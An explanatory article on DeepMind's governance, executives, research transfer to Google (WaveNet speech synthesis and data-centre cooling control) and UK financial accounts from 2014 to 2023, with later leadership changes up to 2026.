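# DeepMind's executive team under Google ownership, 2014 to 2023

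## Who ran DeepMind: the legal board and the executive team

DeepMind was an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its own AI research team, to form Google DeepMind. Between the purchase and the merger, DeepMind produced AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. He became famous, but three people who managed the laboratory with him mostly did not. Koray Kavukcuoglu led research, Lila Ibrahim led operations, and Colin Murdoch led the business side.

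Bloomberg (2018) gave the reported purchase price as £400 million, worth about $660 million at the time, while Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, put it at around $500 million. Google had beaten Facebook to the deal, which the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng* calls Google's largest acquisition in Europe. In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, and DeepMind became an Alphabet company operating alongside Google's own research teams.

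From the day of the sale, none of the people legally responsible for DeepMind's UK company managed the laboratory.

### The statutory directors

Every UK company must have at least one director on the public register at Companies House. These statutory directors approve the accounts and owe legal duties to the company, and a court can hold them liable for neglecting them. A job title such as "chief executive" does not make someone a statutory director. DeepMind's main UK company is DeepMind Technologies Limited (company number 07386350).

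Before the sale, DeepMind's board was made up of founders and investors, like that of most start-ups. According to Companies House, Hassabis became a director in December 2010, and Luke Nosek, a venture capitalist, joined in February 2011. Legg, Suleyman and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor, all joined on the same day, a year after Hassabis. On 24 January 2014 Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Nosek left the board, along with Bart Swanson, an executive who had joined the previous summer. Suleyman had also been company secretary since 2010, and a company belonging to the law firm Taylor Wessing took over that post. None of the founders has been a director since.

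Their successors were as follows.

| Director | Term | Occupation on the register | Correspondence address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Yi | 24 January 2014 to the present | Attorney | 1600 Amphitheatre Parkway, Mountain View, California |
| Graham Law | 24 January 2014 to 16 November 2015 | Corporate director | Gordon House, Barrow Street, Dublin |
| Daniel Brunton | 24 January 2014 to 7 June 2016 | Solicitor | 5 New Street Square, London |
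| Ronan Harris | 16 November 2015 to 25 October 2022 | Company director | Gordon House, Barrow Street, Dublin |
| Valentine Bohan | 29 December 2022 to the present | Business executive | Gordon House, Barrow Street, Dublin |

A sixth man, Paul Manicle, joined and left on the same day in November 2015, when Harris replaced Law. Manicle was a regional controller (a senior finance post) at the Dublin address.

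Directors have to state an occupation on the register but not an employer, so their addresses are the best guide to whom they worked for. Yi gave the address of Google's headquarters, so he was almost certainly a Google lawyer. Law, Harris and Bohan gave the address of Google's Irish head office, and their occupations suggest they worked in management rather than research. Brunton shared an address with Taylor Wessing's secretarial company, so he was probably an outside solicitor who helped with the handover. After Brunton left in June 2016, Yi and Harris were the only directors for more than six years, and Yi was the sole director for about nine weeks at the end of 2022.

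Large groups own hundreds of companies and commonly fill the boards of their subsidiaries with lawyers and finance managers, who make sure that accounts and filings are in order. But this meant that, from the month Google bought DeepMind, nobody who directed its research had a vote on the board of its main UK company.

Large UK companies must publish a statement each year explaining how their directors met their duty, under section 172 of the Companies Act, to promote the company's success. In DeepMind's statement for 2023, *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, the directors wrote that authority for operational decisions is "delegated to management on a day-to-day basis". They added, correctly, that this is normal for a company of its size. The managers could therefore run the laboratory without asking Yi or Bohan about each project. However, the directors kept the legal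 responsibility, and a board can normally take back powers it has delegated. A company's owner can in turn dismiss its board, so the authority of Hassabis and the other managers ultimately depended on Google's group.

In the same statement, the directors wrote that management reports to the Alphabet board on business relationships, research collaborations and compliance, and that the company's own directors then share in that information. DeepMind's managers therefore answered to Alphabet, while the local board was kept informed. The directors also wrote that other Alphabet companies directly employ the workforce. DeepMind Technologies Limited by then supplied research to the rest of the group and employed nobody directly. The statement covers the year of the merger and its phrasing is standard, so it would be rash to assume the same arrangements existed in 2014. It also doesn't show how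 freely the managers used the authority they had.

### The executive team

Day-to-day control lay with the executive team. Its main members between the purchase and the merger were these.

| Executive | Post at DeepMind | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive | 2010 to the merger |
| Shane Legg | Chief scientist | 2010 to the merger |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Head of applied work | 2010 to 2019 |
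| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Founder of the deep learning team, later vice-president of research | About 2012 to the merger |
| Colin Murdoch | Leader of the Applied team, later chief business officer | 2015 to the merger |
| Lila Ibrahim | Chief operating officer | April 2018 to the merger |

The executive team was organized like the laboratory, which Bloomberg described in 2018 as having one division for pure AI research and another for applications, particularly in health. Suleyman, one of the three founders, was in charge of applications. In December 2019 he announced that he was leaving for a policy job at Google, and he has since become chief executive of Microsoft AI, as Gizmodo notes. Neither of the two remaining founders focused mainly on applied work, and Murdoch, a manager who had joined after Google bought DeepMind, became responsible for more of the laboratory's work with Google's products.

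Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind the longest of the three. Born in Turkey, he worked as an aerospace engineer before turning to computer science. He earned his doctorate at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. He then worked at NEC Laboratories America, a corporate research centre, and left it to join DeepMind.

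Sources disagree on when Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind. Albergotti and T-VINE's *Turkish AI pioneer Koray Kavukcuoglu takes the helm at Google DeepMind* give 2012, while other accounts give 2013 or 2014. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) quotes two memos to staff from 5 August 2026 that help to settle the date. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote of Kavukcuoglu's "13 years" at DeepMind, and Hassabis wrote that he and Kavukcuoglu had worked together for "over 13 years". That puts his arrival before August 2013 and rules out 2014. Late 2012 would fit both memos and the two sources that give that year, so 2012 is the best answer, though early 2013 would also fit the memos. On either date, he joined while DeepMind was still an independent start-up, before Google bought it.

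Kavukcuoglu started DeepMind's deep learning team. Its early successes included Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score, and WaveNet, a model that generates speech. He then moved up into management. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, LeCun described his former student as a great engineer who picked up rare skills in managing research along the way. The Royal Academy of Engineering's 2022 profile, *Koray Kavukcuoglu FREng*, also credits him with the skills "needed to run a large and very successful research organisation". A profile honouring a new fellow is bound to be generous, but it confirms that his job was to run the research organisation, not just one team within it.

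Many later accounts call Koray Kavukcuoglu DeepMind's chief technology officer, but that appears to be wrong for the years before the merger. The Academy's profile gives his title as "VP of Research & Technology", and in April 2023 SiliconANGLE (2023) still called him DeepMind's vice-president of research. Google's *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, a speaker page for the company's I/O developer conference of May 2024, lists him as chief technology officer. He therefore took that title at Google DeepMind, at some point in the thirteen months after the merger.

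Ibrahim came from outside both DeepMind and AI research. She began at Intel as a microprocessor designer and programmer, led the group that made products for emerging markets, and worked with the chief executive, Craig Barrett. She left Intel in 2010 and became chief of staff to the investor John Doerr at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. From August 2013 to November 2017 she was at the online education company Coursera, first as president and then as chief operating officer. She spent more than 50 hours in interviews before DeepMind hired her, according to *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana* (Royle, 2026).

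Hassabis announced Lila Ibrahim's appointment as DeepMind's first chief operating officer on 11 April 2018. DeepMind by then had more than 700 staff in four research laboratories, as well as a small office in Menlo Park, California. In *Our first COO Lila Ibrahim takes DeepMind to the next level* (2018), Hassabis wrote that she would work with him to "design, build and manage our next phase of growth". He did not list the duties he was handing over, so her remit has to come from later descriptions.

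By her own account on Constellation Research's *Lila Ibrahim*, Ibrahim was responsible for teams in engineering, virtual environments (the simulated worlds in which DeepMind trained its programs), programme management and operations. The World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim* adds governance and ethics, policy, communications, and "People & Culture" (personnel). These cover most of a chief executive's duties in a laboratory of that size, apart from the science and the relationship with the owner, so it seems fair to conclude that she took them over from Hassabis. That would have left him freer for research, with Kavukcuoglu managing the researchers. Conference biographies are loose evidence, though, because they don't distinguish between functions she ran herself and those whose heads reported to her. The Forum's version also dates from after the merger.

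Murdoch trained as an electronics and software engineer. He worked in start-ups and at Thomson Reuters before joining DeepMind in 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *Colin Murdoch*. He led the Applied team, which adapted DeepMind's research for use in Google's products and infrastructure, and rose to chief business officer. Isomorphic Labs' *Colin Murdoch* describes the later job as leading business and technology teams to improve products "across Google and Alphabet". He was also responsible for finance, strategy and partnerships. His position was unusual for a business chief because his customers were mostly other parts of the group that owned DeepMind.

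The clearest example of how he worked with Alphabet is Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug discovery company that began as an idea inside DeepMind about what to do with AlphaFold. In an interview with Isomorphic Labs (2024), Murdoch recalled that the team considered which fields could use the technology, settled on biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, and "brought the idea to the leaders at Alphabet", who saw the same promise in it. Isomorphic launched in 2021 as a separate Alphabet company with Hassabis as its chief executive. Murdoch had every reason to remember the episode as smooth. Even so, DeepMind's executives found the opportunity and drew up the plan, then needed Alphabet's backing to turn it into a company.

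### The merger and what followed

On 20 April 2023 Pichai announced that DeepMind and the Brain team would become one unit. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier. In his message to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) also cited speed, along with a need "to simplify the way we make decisions".

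Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit. Of the other members of DeepMind's executive team, Kavukcuoglu gained the most. He took charge of a new Scientific Board, which was to oversee the progress and direction of research across the unit, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of Google Brain, now reported to him. Eli Collins, who had run products at Google Research, joined Hassabis's leadership team as vice-president of product. Hassabis announced no new posts for Ibrahim or Murdoch, who stayed on as chief operating officer and chief business officer.

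Jeff Dean's appointment as Google's chief scientist limited Hassabis's authority. Dean, a senior Google engineer, reported to Pichai, Google's chief executive. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Dean would work alongside Hassabis and lead the most important technical projects in AI, beginning with a series of "powerful, multimodal AI models", which handle images and sound as well as text. Hassabis had gained Google Brain's researchers and more computing power, but in exchange, the leader of the first big project under the new arrangement did not report to him.

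In June 2025 Kavukcuoglu became Google's chief AI architect, charged with getting Gemini models into its products faster. Albergotti wrote that he would report directly to Pichai, keep his post at Google DeepMind and move from London to Mountain View. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu has led the unit since then as senior vice-president, responsible for the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. He reports to Pichai, and nobody holds the title of chief executive. Dean left Google the same day Hassabis stepped down to start a company, and took with him Oriol Vinyals, who had co-led Gemini with Kavukcuoglu.

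Ibrahim and Murdoch have both moved away from running the laboratory day to day. Ibrahim's work had already become more outward-facing after the merger, when her responsibilities included partnerships, legal affairs and government relations, according to the Milken Institute's *Lila Ibrahim*. By the spring of 2026 she was chief AI readiness officer, a new post in which she helps institutions and societies prepare for AI, according to AI Magazine's *Top100 Women 2026* (2026). Murdoch became president of Isomorphic Labs in March 2024 and runs that company day to day under Hassabis. He initially kept his job at Google DeepMind, but Isomorphic's current biography of him describes that job in the past tense.

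Accounts of the August 2026 change conflict. Hassabis told staff that he wanted time for "the big picture". *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking who said that nobody had pushed him out. But in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three engineers said that Google was moving power from London to Mountain View, and one thought that Google's trouble with its models might have sped this up. A Google spokesperson denied any such shift. The Information played down the change, saying that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day.

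## How DeepMind's research reached Google: speech and data-centre cooling

Two DeepMind projects went into everyday use at Google between 2016 and 2018. WaveNet made Google Assistant's voice sound more natural. The other project cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres, at first by advising the operators and later by controlling the equipment directly. DeepMind could not have done either project alone, because Google owned the voice recordings, the cooling equipment and the products.

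### How WaveNet generates speech

In 2016 most text-to-speech systems were concatenative. A voice actor recorded many hours of speech, and software cut the recordings into tiny pieces and joined them into new sentences. Changing the speaker or the tone meant recording a new database. Parametric systems avoided this by computing the sound from adjustable parameters, but they usually sounded less natural.

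Van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, trained a neural network to produce the sound wave itself. Digital audio stores a wave as a sequence of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the wave at one instant. The first WaveNet worked at 16 kHz, or 16,000 samples per second, and predicted each sample from the ones before it:

$$P(\text{waveform}) = P(x_1) \times P(x_2 \mid x_1) \times P(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \times \cdots \times P(x_T \mid \text{all earlier samples})$$

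Here $x_1$ is the first sample of the waveform, $x_T$ is the last, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula gives the probability of the waveform as the probability of the first sample, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. This holds for any sequence, and the network estimates each term. The researchers rounded every sample to one of 256 levels, so each prediction is a list of 256 probabilities. To generate speech, the program picks a level at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and predicts the next one. The network also receives a description of the text, including the current phoneme, syllable and word, which determines the words spoken.

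The formula lets every earlier sample affect the next, but a real network can only take in a limited stretch of sound. WaveNet processes that stretch with causal convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter along a sequence and computes each output from a few inputs, and a causal one never uses inputs from later in the sequence. The simplest filter has two taps, so it combines the current value with the one before. Ten layers of these filters would cover only 11 samples, far too few for speech.

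The solution was to dilate the filters, which means leaving gaps between the taps. The first layer combines values one step apart, the second combines values two steps apart, the third four, and the gap keeps doubling until it reaches 512 in the tenth layer. Each layer extends the network's reach by the size of its gap, so the ten together cover

$$1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512) = 1 + 1{,}023 = 1{,}024 \text{ samples.}$$

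At 16 kHz, a block of ten WaveNet layers covers 64 milliseconds of audio. Repeating the block extends this, and the text-to-speech models covered 240 milliseconds. That was still too short to capture the intonation of a sentence, and the network sometimes stressed the wrong words. The researchers fixed this by having a separate model predict the pitch and feeding its predictions to WaveNet.

Listeners rated the naturalness of speech from 1 to 5. Van den Oord and Dieleman (2016) reported in the blog post *WaveNet* that the scores came from blind tests, with more than 500 ratings on 100 sentences.

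| Speech | US English | Mandarin Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Concatenative | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Human recordings | 4.55 | 4.21 |

WaveNet closed 51% of the gap between the best older system and human speech in English, and 69% in Mandarin. The comparison was fair because the researchers built the older systems from the same recordings and descriptions of the text, but they used only one professional speaker in each language.

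Kavukcuoglu's researchers did most of the work at this stage. He was one of the paper's nine authors, and Google credits WaveNet to his team. But Google's speech staff were involved from the start. One author, Heiga Zen, worked at Google rather than DeepMind, and the recordings came from the databases used to build Google's English and Mandarin voices.

### Making WaveNet fast enough for a product

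WaveNet trained quickly because the training recordings were complete, so the network could make all its predictions at once. Generating new speech was slow because the network had to finish each sample before starting the next. *Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported a speed of 172 samples per second on a graphics processor. The improved version of WaveNet in that paper needed 24,000 samples for each second of audio, so a three-second answer would have taken about seven minutes. Other researchers had made WaveNet run in real time by shrinking the network, but this made the sound much worse.

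The DeepMind team instead trained a second network, the "student", to imitate a finished WaveNet, the "teacher". The student starts with random noise for the whole utterance and turns it into speech without waiting for its own earlier output. The teacher then estimates how probable each of the student's samples is, given the samples before it. This step is fast, because by then the student's waveform is complete. Finally, the training program adjusts the student to reduce the difference between the two networks' probability distributions, $P_S$ for the student and $P_T$ for the teacher:

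$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_S \,\|\, P_T) = H(P_S, P_T) - H(P_S)$$

The first term on the right, the cross-entropy, is small when the student produces audio to which the teacher assigns a high probability. The second, the entropy, measures how varied the student's output is. Subtracting the entropy rewards variety, and without this term the student would learn to produce near silence. The paper gives the example of white noise, a steady hiss whose samples vary at random around zero. The most probable value at every instant is zero, so the most probable waveform is complete silence.

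When the student model was trained only to match the teacher, its speech sounded like whispering. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for errors in the loudness of different frequencies. They added further penalties to discourage mispronunciation and noise.

The student model generated more than 500,000 samples per second, nearly 3,000 times as many as the original and over 20 times faster than real time. Listeners gave the student and teacher models the same score, 4.41, compared with 4.19 for the best concatenative system. The improvement on WaveNet's score of 4.21 the year before came from using more samples per second and more possible values for each sample.

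On 4 October 2017 Google Assistant began using the faster WaveNet for US English and Japanese. *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* (van den Oord and Walters, 2017) reports that the model took 50 milliseconds to produce one second of speech. The score for the main US English voice rose from 4.186 to 4.347, closing about a third of the gap with human speech, which scored 4.667. The largest gain was for a voice with only nine hours of recordings, which rose from 3.418 to 3.966. WaveNet could learn from several speakers at once, which made it most useful where Google had little data.

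The launch came 13 months after the first paper. Kavukcuoglu's researchers had solved the speed problem, and he and Hassabis co-authored the second paper. But van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin (2017), in *High-fidelity speech synthesis with WaveNet*, wrote that fitting the model into the Assistant took "an equally significant engineering effort" by Google's speech team and DeepMind's Applied team, which Murdoch led. Their account is probably reliable, since the researchers had no obvious reason to play down their own share. The engineers had to make the system respond quickly and work dependably for millions of users.

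Google then sold the technology to other companies. Aharon (2018) announced the service that March in *Introducing Cloud Text-to-Speech powered by DeepMind WaveNet technology*. It offered 32 voices, some of them from WaveNet, for uses such as call centres and talking devices. Aharon was a product manager at Google, so Google's staff were by then in charge of the product. He reported that the US English WaveNet voices scored over 20% higher than the service's standard voices. In the 2017 paper, the lead over the best concatenative voice was about 5%, so much of the larger gap is probably due to comparison with weaker voices.

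Google later used WaveNet in almost all its services, including for the spoken directions in Google Maps, according to *How Google DeepMind Turns AI Research into Application*, an Intel article based on a podcast interview with Murdoch.

Google released its newest speech models, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper Flash-Lite TTS, in September 2026. Rechis and Cowen (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*, call them Google's most expressive audio models yet. Deutscher (2026), in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models*, reports that they cover 130 and 101 languages respectively and can copy a voice from a 30-second recording if the speaker has agreed. Google uses them in products such as Gemini Notebook and the video editor Google Vids. Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech AI* promotes newer voices but still lists WaveNet among those it sells, ten years after the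 first WaveNet paper.

### Advising data-centre operators, 2016

The cooling project began at Google. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016), Richard Evans, a research engineer at DeepMind, and Jim Gao, a data-centre engineer at Google, wrote that Google had started applying machine learning to its data centres two years earlier, and that DeepMind's researchers had joined in the previous few months.

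Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat that servers give off. The best settings for this equipment depend on the weather, the load and how the machines affect one another, and they differ from site to site. Evans, Gao and their colleagues trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict the data centre's future power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended change would not push the site beyond its limits. The system only gave advice, and human operators decided whether to follow it.

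In a test at one working data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and produced the lowest PUE the site had ever recorded. The baseline was the same site with the recommendations switched off, which is a sensible comparison, but the published evidence is a graph of one "typical" day. The post also describes the saving as "up to" 40% in one place but as a consistent 40% in another.

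Evans and Gao also reported a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the part of the PUE above 1, which represents the energy used by everything except the computers. For example, a data centre with a PUE of 1.12 uses 12 units of energy on cooling, electrical losses and other overhead for every 100 its computers use. Cutting the 12 by 15% leaves 10.2, which lowers the PUE to 1.102 and total energy use from 112 units to 110.2, a saving of only 1.6%.

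The two figures are consistent if cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead, since 40% of three-eighths is 15%. eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) misstated the second figure, reporting that Google had cut "overall energy usage by 15 percent". In the example above, that would bring total use down to 95.2 units, less than the computers alone consume. The actual saving of 1.6% is still a lot of energy in a large data centre, and Google could achieve it without replacing the cooling plant.

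### Direct control, 2018

The operators learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling across more machines, but complained that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. They asked whether it could make the changes itself. In August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced a version that made them automatically. Gao had moved to DeepMind by then. Google's copy of the announcement (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) adds Amanda Gasparik, a Google employee, as first author.

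Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in Google's cloud. The networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use within its safety limits and sent instructions back to the data centre.

Software written largely by DeepMind now chose the settings, and its designers built in eight safeguards. The system estimated its own uncertainty and discarded low-confidence actions. It checked the rest against limits set by Google's operators, and the data centre's local controls checked the instructions again before acting. The system was monitored continuously for breaches, and any breach automatically switched the plant to a neutral state. The handover was gradual to avoid sudden changes. The cloud system and the plant stayed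 in constant contact, and conventional control rules could take over if needed. The operators could overrule the system or switch it off at any time.

Energy savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, which Gamble and Gao attributed to more training data. They measured efficiency as the electrical power needed per ton of cooling (about 3.5 kW of heat removed). This is a better measure than the raw electricity bill because it accounts for the amount of cooling.

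The baseline was weaker because Gamble and Gao compared the system with the sites' past performance, and a data centre can change in other ways over nine months. The seasons may also have helped, as one operator said the system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water. Because the 2016 and 2018 tests used different measures and baselines, the 30% can't be added to the earlier 40%, and the lower number doesn't show that direct control worked less well. The designers had also restricted the system to a narrow range of settings for safety, giving up some possible savings.

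### The trial at two commercial sites

The best evidence comes from outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a similar system with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. Of the paper's 36 authors, 14 worked at DeepMind, 13 at Google and 9 at Trane. The two test sites were a cooling plant serving several university buildings and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

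Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results, in this case for using less energy. Every five minutes the program evaluated about 100,000 possible combinations of settings, all of which met the plant's rules for operating the equipment. It discarded any it predicted would break one of 24 further limits on conditions such as temperature. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after penalising uncertain predictions, but occasionally tried a less certain one to learn. The researchers retrained the model every day with the latest data.

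The researchers took much more care over the baseline. At each site, the program and Trane's conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's decisions would not affect the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. They had also tuned the conventional controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

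The program saved about 9% of the plant's energy at one site, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies as the university, and 13% at the other. It kept within its temperature and other limits about as often as the conventional controller did. Luo and colleagues argued that savings at an ordinary building would probably be higher, because few have such a well-tuned controller. However, the savings could well be smaller in a long, hot summer, because the program did best in cool weather and when demand was low, and the trials took place as summer gave way to cooler months.

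### How much did Google save overall?

The 2016 figures came from one site. By 2018 the system was running in "multiple" data centres, but Gamble and Gao did not say how many. Neither announcement gives the electricity saved across all of Google's data centres, or enough information to calculate it. A 40% or 30% saving at some sites may not hold at others, because each has its own equipment and climate.

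The 2026 survey gives no newer figure for Google. It bases its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling on the two trials with Trane, which it describes as experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres without a public source showing that they used reinforcement learning rather than another form of predictive control. That may be too strict, since Luo and colleagues wrote that their core algorithm was similar to the one in Google's data centres. But the survey is right that the Trane trials provide stronger evidence. The 9% and 13% savings come from controlled comparisons, while the larger figures come from company announcements with much less detail.

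Google also had a separate cooling project that should not be credited to DeepMind. In *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (2018), Lu, Ryu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor.

### The Applied team's other work

Murdoch's job was to match DeepMind's researchers with product teams that had problems to solve. He joked that it sometimes felt like running a dating service, according to Intel, and not every match worked. In 2018 DeepMind worked with the Android team to extend phones' battery life. It also helped Google Maps predict arrival times more accurately in cities including Berlin, Jakarta and São Paulo, using neural networks that represent how roads connect. Murdoch (2022) added in *Maximising the impact of our breakthroughs* that MuZero, which DeepMind first developed to play games, was helping to compress YouTube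 videos.

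## What the UK accounts show about losses, loans and profits

Google used DeepMind's speech and cooling systems for years before it paid fees that covered the cost of the research. Until 2019, Google covered most of the shortfall with loans to DeepMind Technologies Limited, the laboratory's main UK company. A Google company then cancelled the loans, and from 2020 other companies in the group paid the UK company fees slightly above its costs. As a result, the company went from a £477 million loss in 2019 to a £44 million profit in 2020.

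### Ten years of figures

The amounts below are in millions of pounds, and a dash marks a missing figure. Turnover means revenue in UK accounts, and administration expenses include staff costs.

| Year | Turnover | Administration expenses | Staff costs | Profit or loss after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | nil | – | – | – |
| 2015 | nil | – | 44 | −54 |
| 2016 | 40 | 164 | 105 | −127 (before tax) |
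| 2017 | 54 | 334 | 200 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | – | 398 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | 468 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | – | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 969 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 595 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 826 | 113 |

The last three rows come from the company's filings. DeepMind's *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements* (2023) covers 2022 and 2021, and DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) covers 2023. The earlier figures come from journalists who read the accounts, including Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017) for staff costs in 2015, Business Insider for 2016 and 2017, and The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* (2020) for staff costs in 2018 and 2019. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) gives expenses for 2019 and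 2020.

Some of the press figures are wrong or doubtful. Business Insider (2017) reported that DeepMind had its first revenue in 2016 and put that year's loss at £164 million, but that was the company's total expenses. The loss before tax was £126.6 million. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* gives staff costs of £473 million for 2019, which conflicts with the £468 million reported when those accounts came out. The article was about the 2020 accounts, so the figure may belong to 2020.

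Staff costs are also a poor guide to salaries because they include travel, office hardware and software, as Quartz noted of the 2016 accounts. DeepMind had about 1,000 employees worldwide when it published its 2019 accounts, so that year's staff costs work out at £468,000 per employee.

### The loans and their cancellation

DeepMind relied on loans from its owner, Alphabet, to keep going. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) reported that £1.04 billion of debt was due for repayment within a year. DeepMind owed £883 million of this to Alphabet, according to City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. With turnover of £103 million, DeepMind could not have repaid this debt from its own income. The due date was less alarming because Alphabet, the main lender, also owned DeepMind and had no obvious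 reason to make it insolvent.

In 2019 Google's Irish unit waived about £1.1 billion of loans and the interest on them, as Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* reported. The lender, Google Ireland Holdings, had no employees and licensed Google's intellectual property to other parts of the group, according to The Irish Times' *Google used ‘double-Irish’ to shift $75.4bn in profits out of Ireland*.

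Under its accounting policy, DeepMind records a debt cancelled by a parent company as a capital contribution, which goes directly into equity (the owner's stake) and never counts as income. The waiver therefore did not reduce the 2019 loss or produce the 2020 profit. In effect, Google had turned its loans into a permanent investment. The 2022 balance sheet still includes a capital contribution of £1,114.8 million, which the directors describe as irrevocable and non-refundable.

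### October 2019: patents out, shares in

In October 2019 DeepMind Technologies Limited transferred intellectual property to another company in the group. City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* linked this to the health team's move to Google, but that explanation seems too narrow because Google was reorganising intellectual property across the whole group. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google to end use of ‘double Irish’* (2020), Google said it was moving these assets from Bermuda to the United States in response to changes in American tax law. In a statement quoted by Silicon Republic, Google gave December 2019 as the start date for licensing from the United States.

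The accounts of Google Ireland Holdings (2022), which was tax resident in Bermuda, contain a likely match. In October 2019 the company received intangible assets from a subsidiary and immediately passed them to its own parent at a carrying value of nil. The accounts do not name the subsidiary, but DeepMind fits because CompTrack's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists Google Ireland Holdings as a former shareholder. The assets may still have been valuable. DeepMind records research costs as expenses in the year it incurs them, so even a valuable patent it develops itself can have no value on the balance sheet.

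In the same month, on 24 October, DeepMind issued 5.25 billion shares at 10p each, for a total of £525 million, according to CompTrack, which compiles company data. The filing list in Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* confirms an issue on that date but does not give the amount. On 28 October the company filed resolutions, a solvency statement by its directors and a new statement of capital, which are the papers a private company files to reduce its share capital. By 2022 DeepMind had one share, with a face value of a hundredth of a penny, so it almost certainly cancelled the new capital within days of creating it.

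The later accounts support the £525 million figure. Between 2017 and 2020 the company lost £1,249 million and then made £44 million, a net loss of £1,205 million. That alone would have left an accumulated deficit of at least £1,205 million at the end of 2020, but the actual deficit was £834 million, so something else must have reduced it by at least £371 million. If the cancelled share capital reduced it by £525 million, the deficit at the end of 2016 was about £154 million, which is plausible given losses of £54 million in 2015 and £127 million before tax in 2016.

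The purpose was probably to meet a legal requirement. A UK company can give assets to its owner only if it has distributable reserves, and years of losses had left DeepMind with none. Cancelling share capital creates such reserves, and waiving a loan can too. Together, they would have outweighed the deficit and allowed DeepMind to give away its intellectual property. It is unclear whether Google paid for the shares in cash or by cancelling more debt, so the £525 million may not be new money for research.

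On 4 November DeepMind Holdings Limited, another UK company in the group, replaced Alphabet on the register as the controller of DeepMind Technologies Limited. DeepMind Technologies Limited had given up intellectual property that might have earned money later. From then on it depended on what the group paid for its work.

### How the cost-plus fee works

Turnover more than tripled in 2020, from £266 million to £826 million. The revenue note in DeepMind's 2022 accounts explains how the company now earns its money. Other companies in the group buy research and development from it, and to set the price "a margin is charged based on the amount of expenses incurred". This is a cost-plus fee, which can be written as

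$$\text{turnover} = \text{expenses} \times (1 + \text{margin}).$$

In 2022 DeepMind had turnover of £1,080.7 million and expenses of £1,009.6 million, leaving an operating profit of £71.1 million, or 7.0% of expenses. Profit after interest and tax was £60.9 million. Operating profit was 8.9% of expenses in 2021 and 9.8% in 2023.

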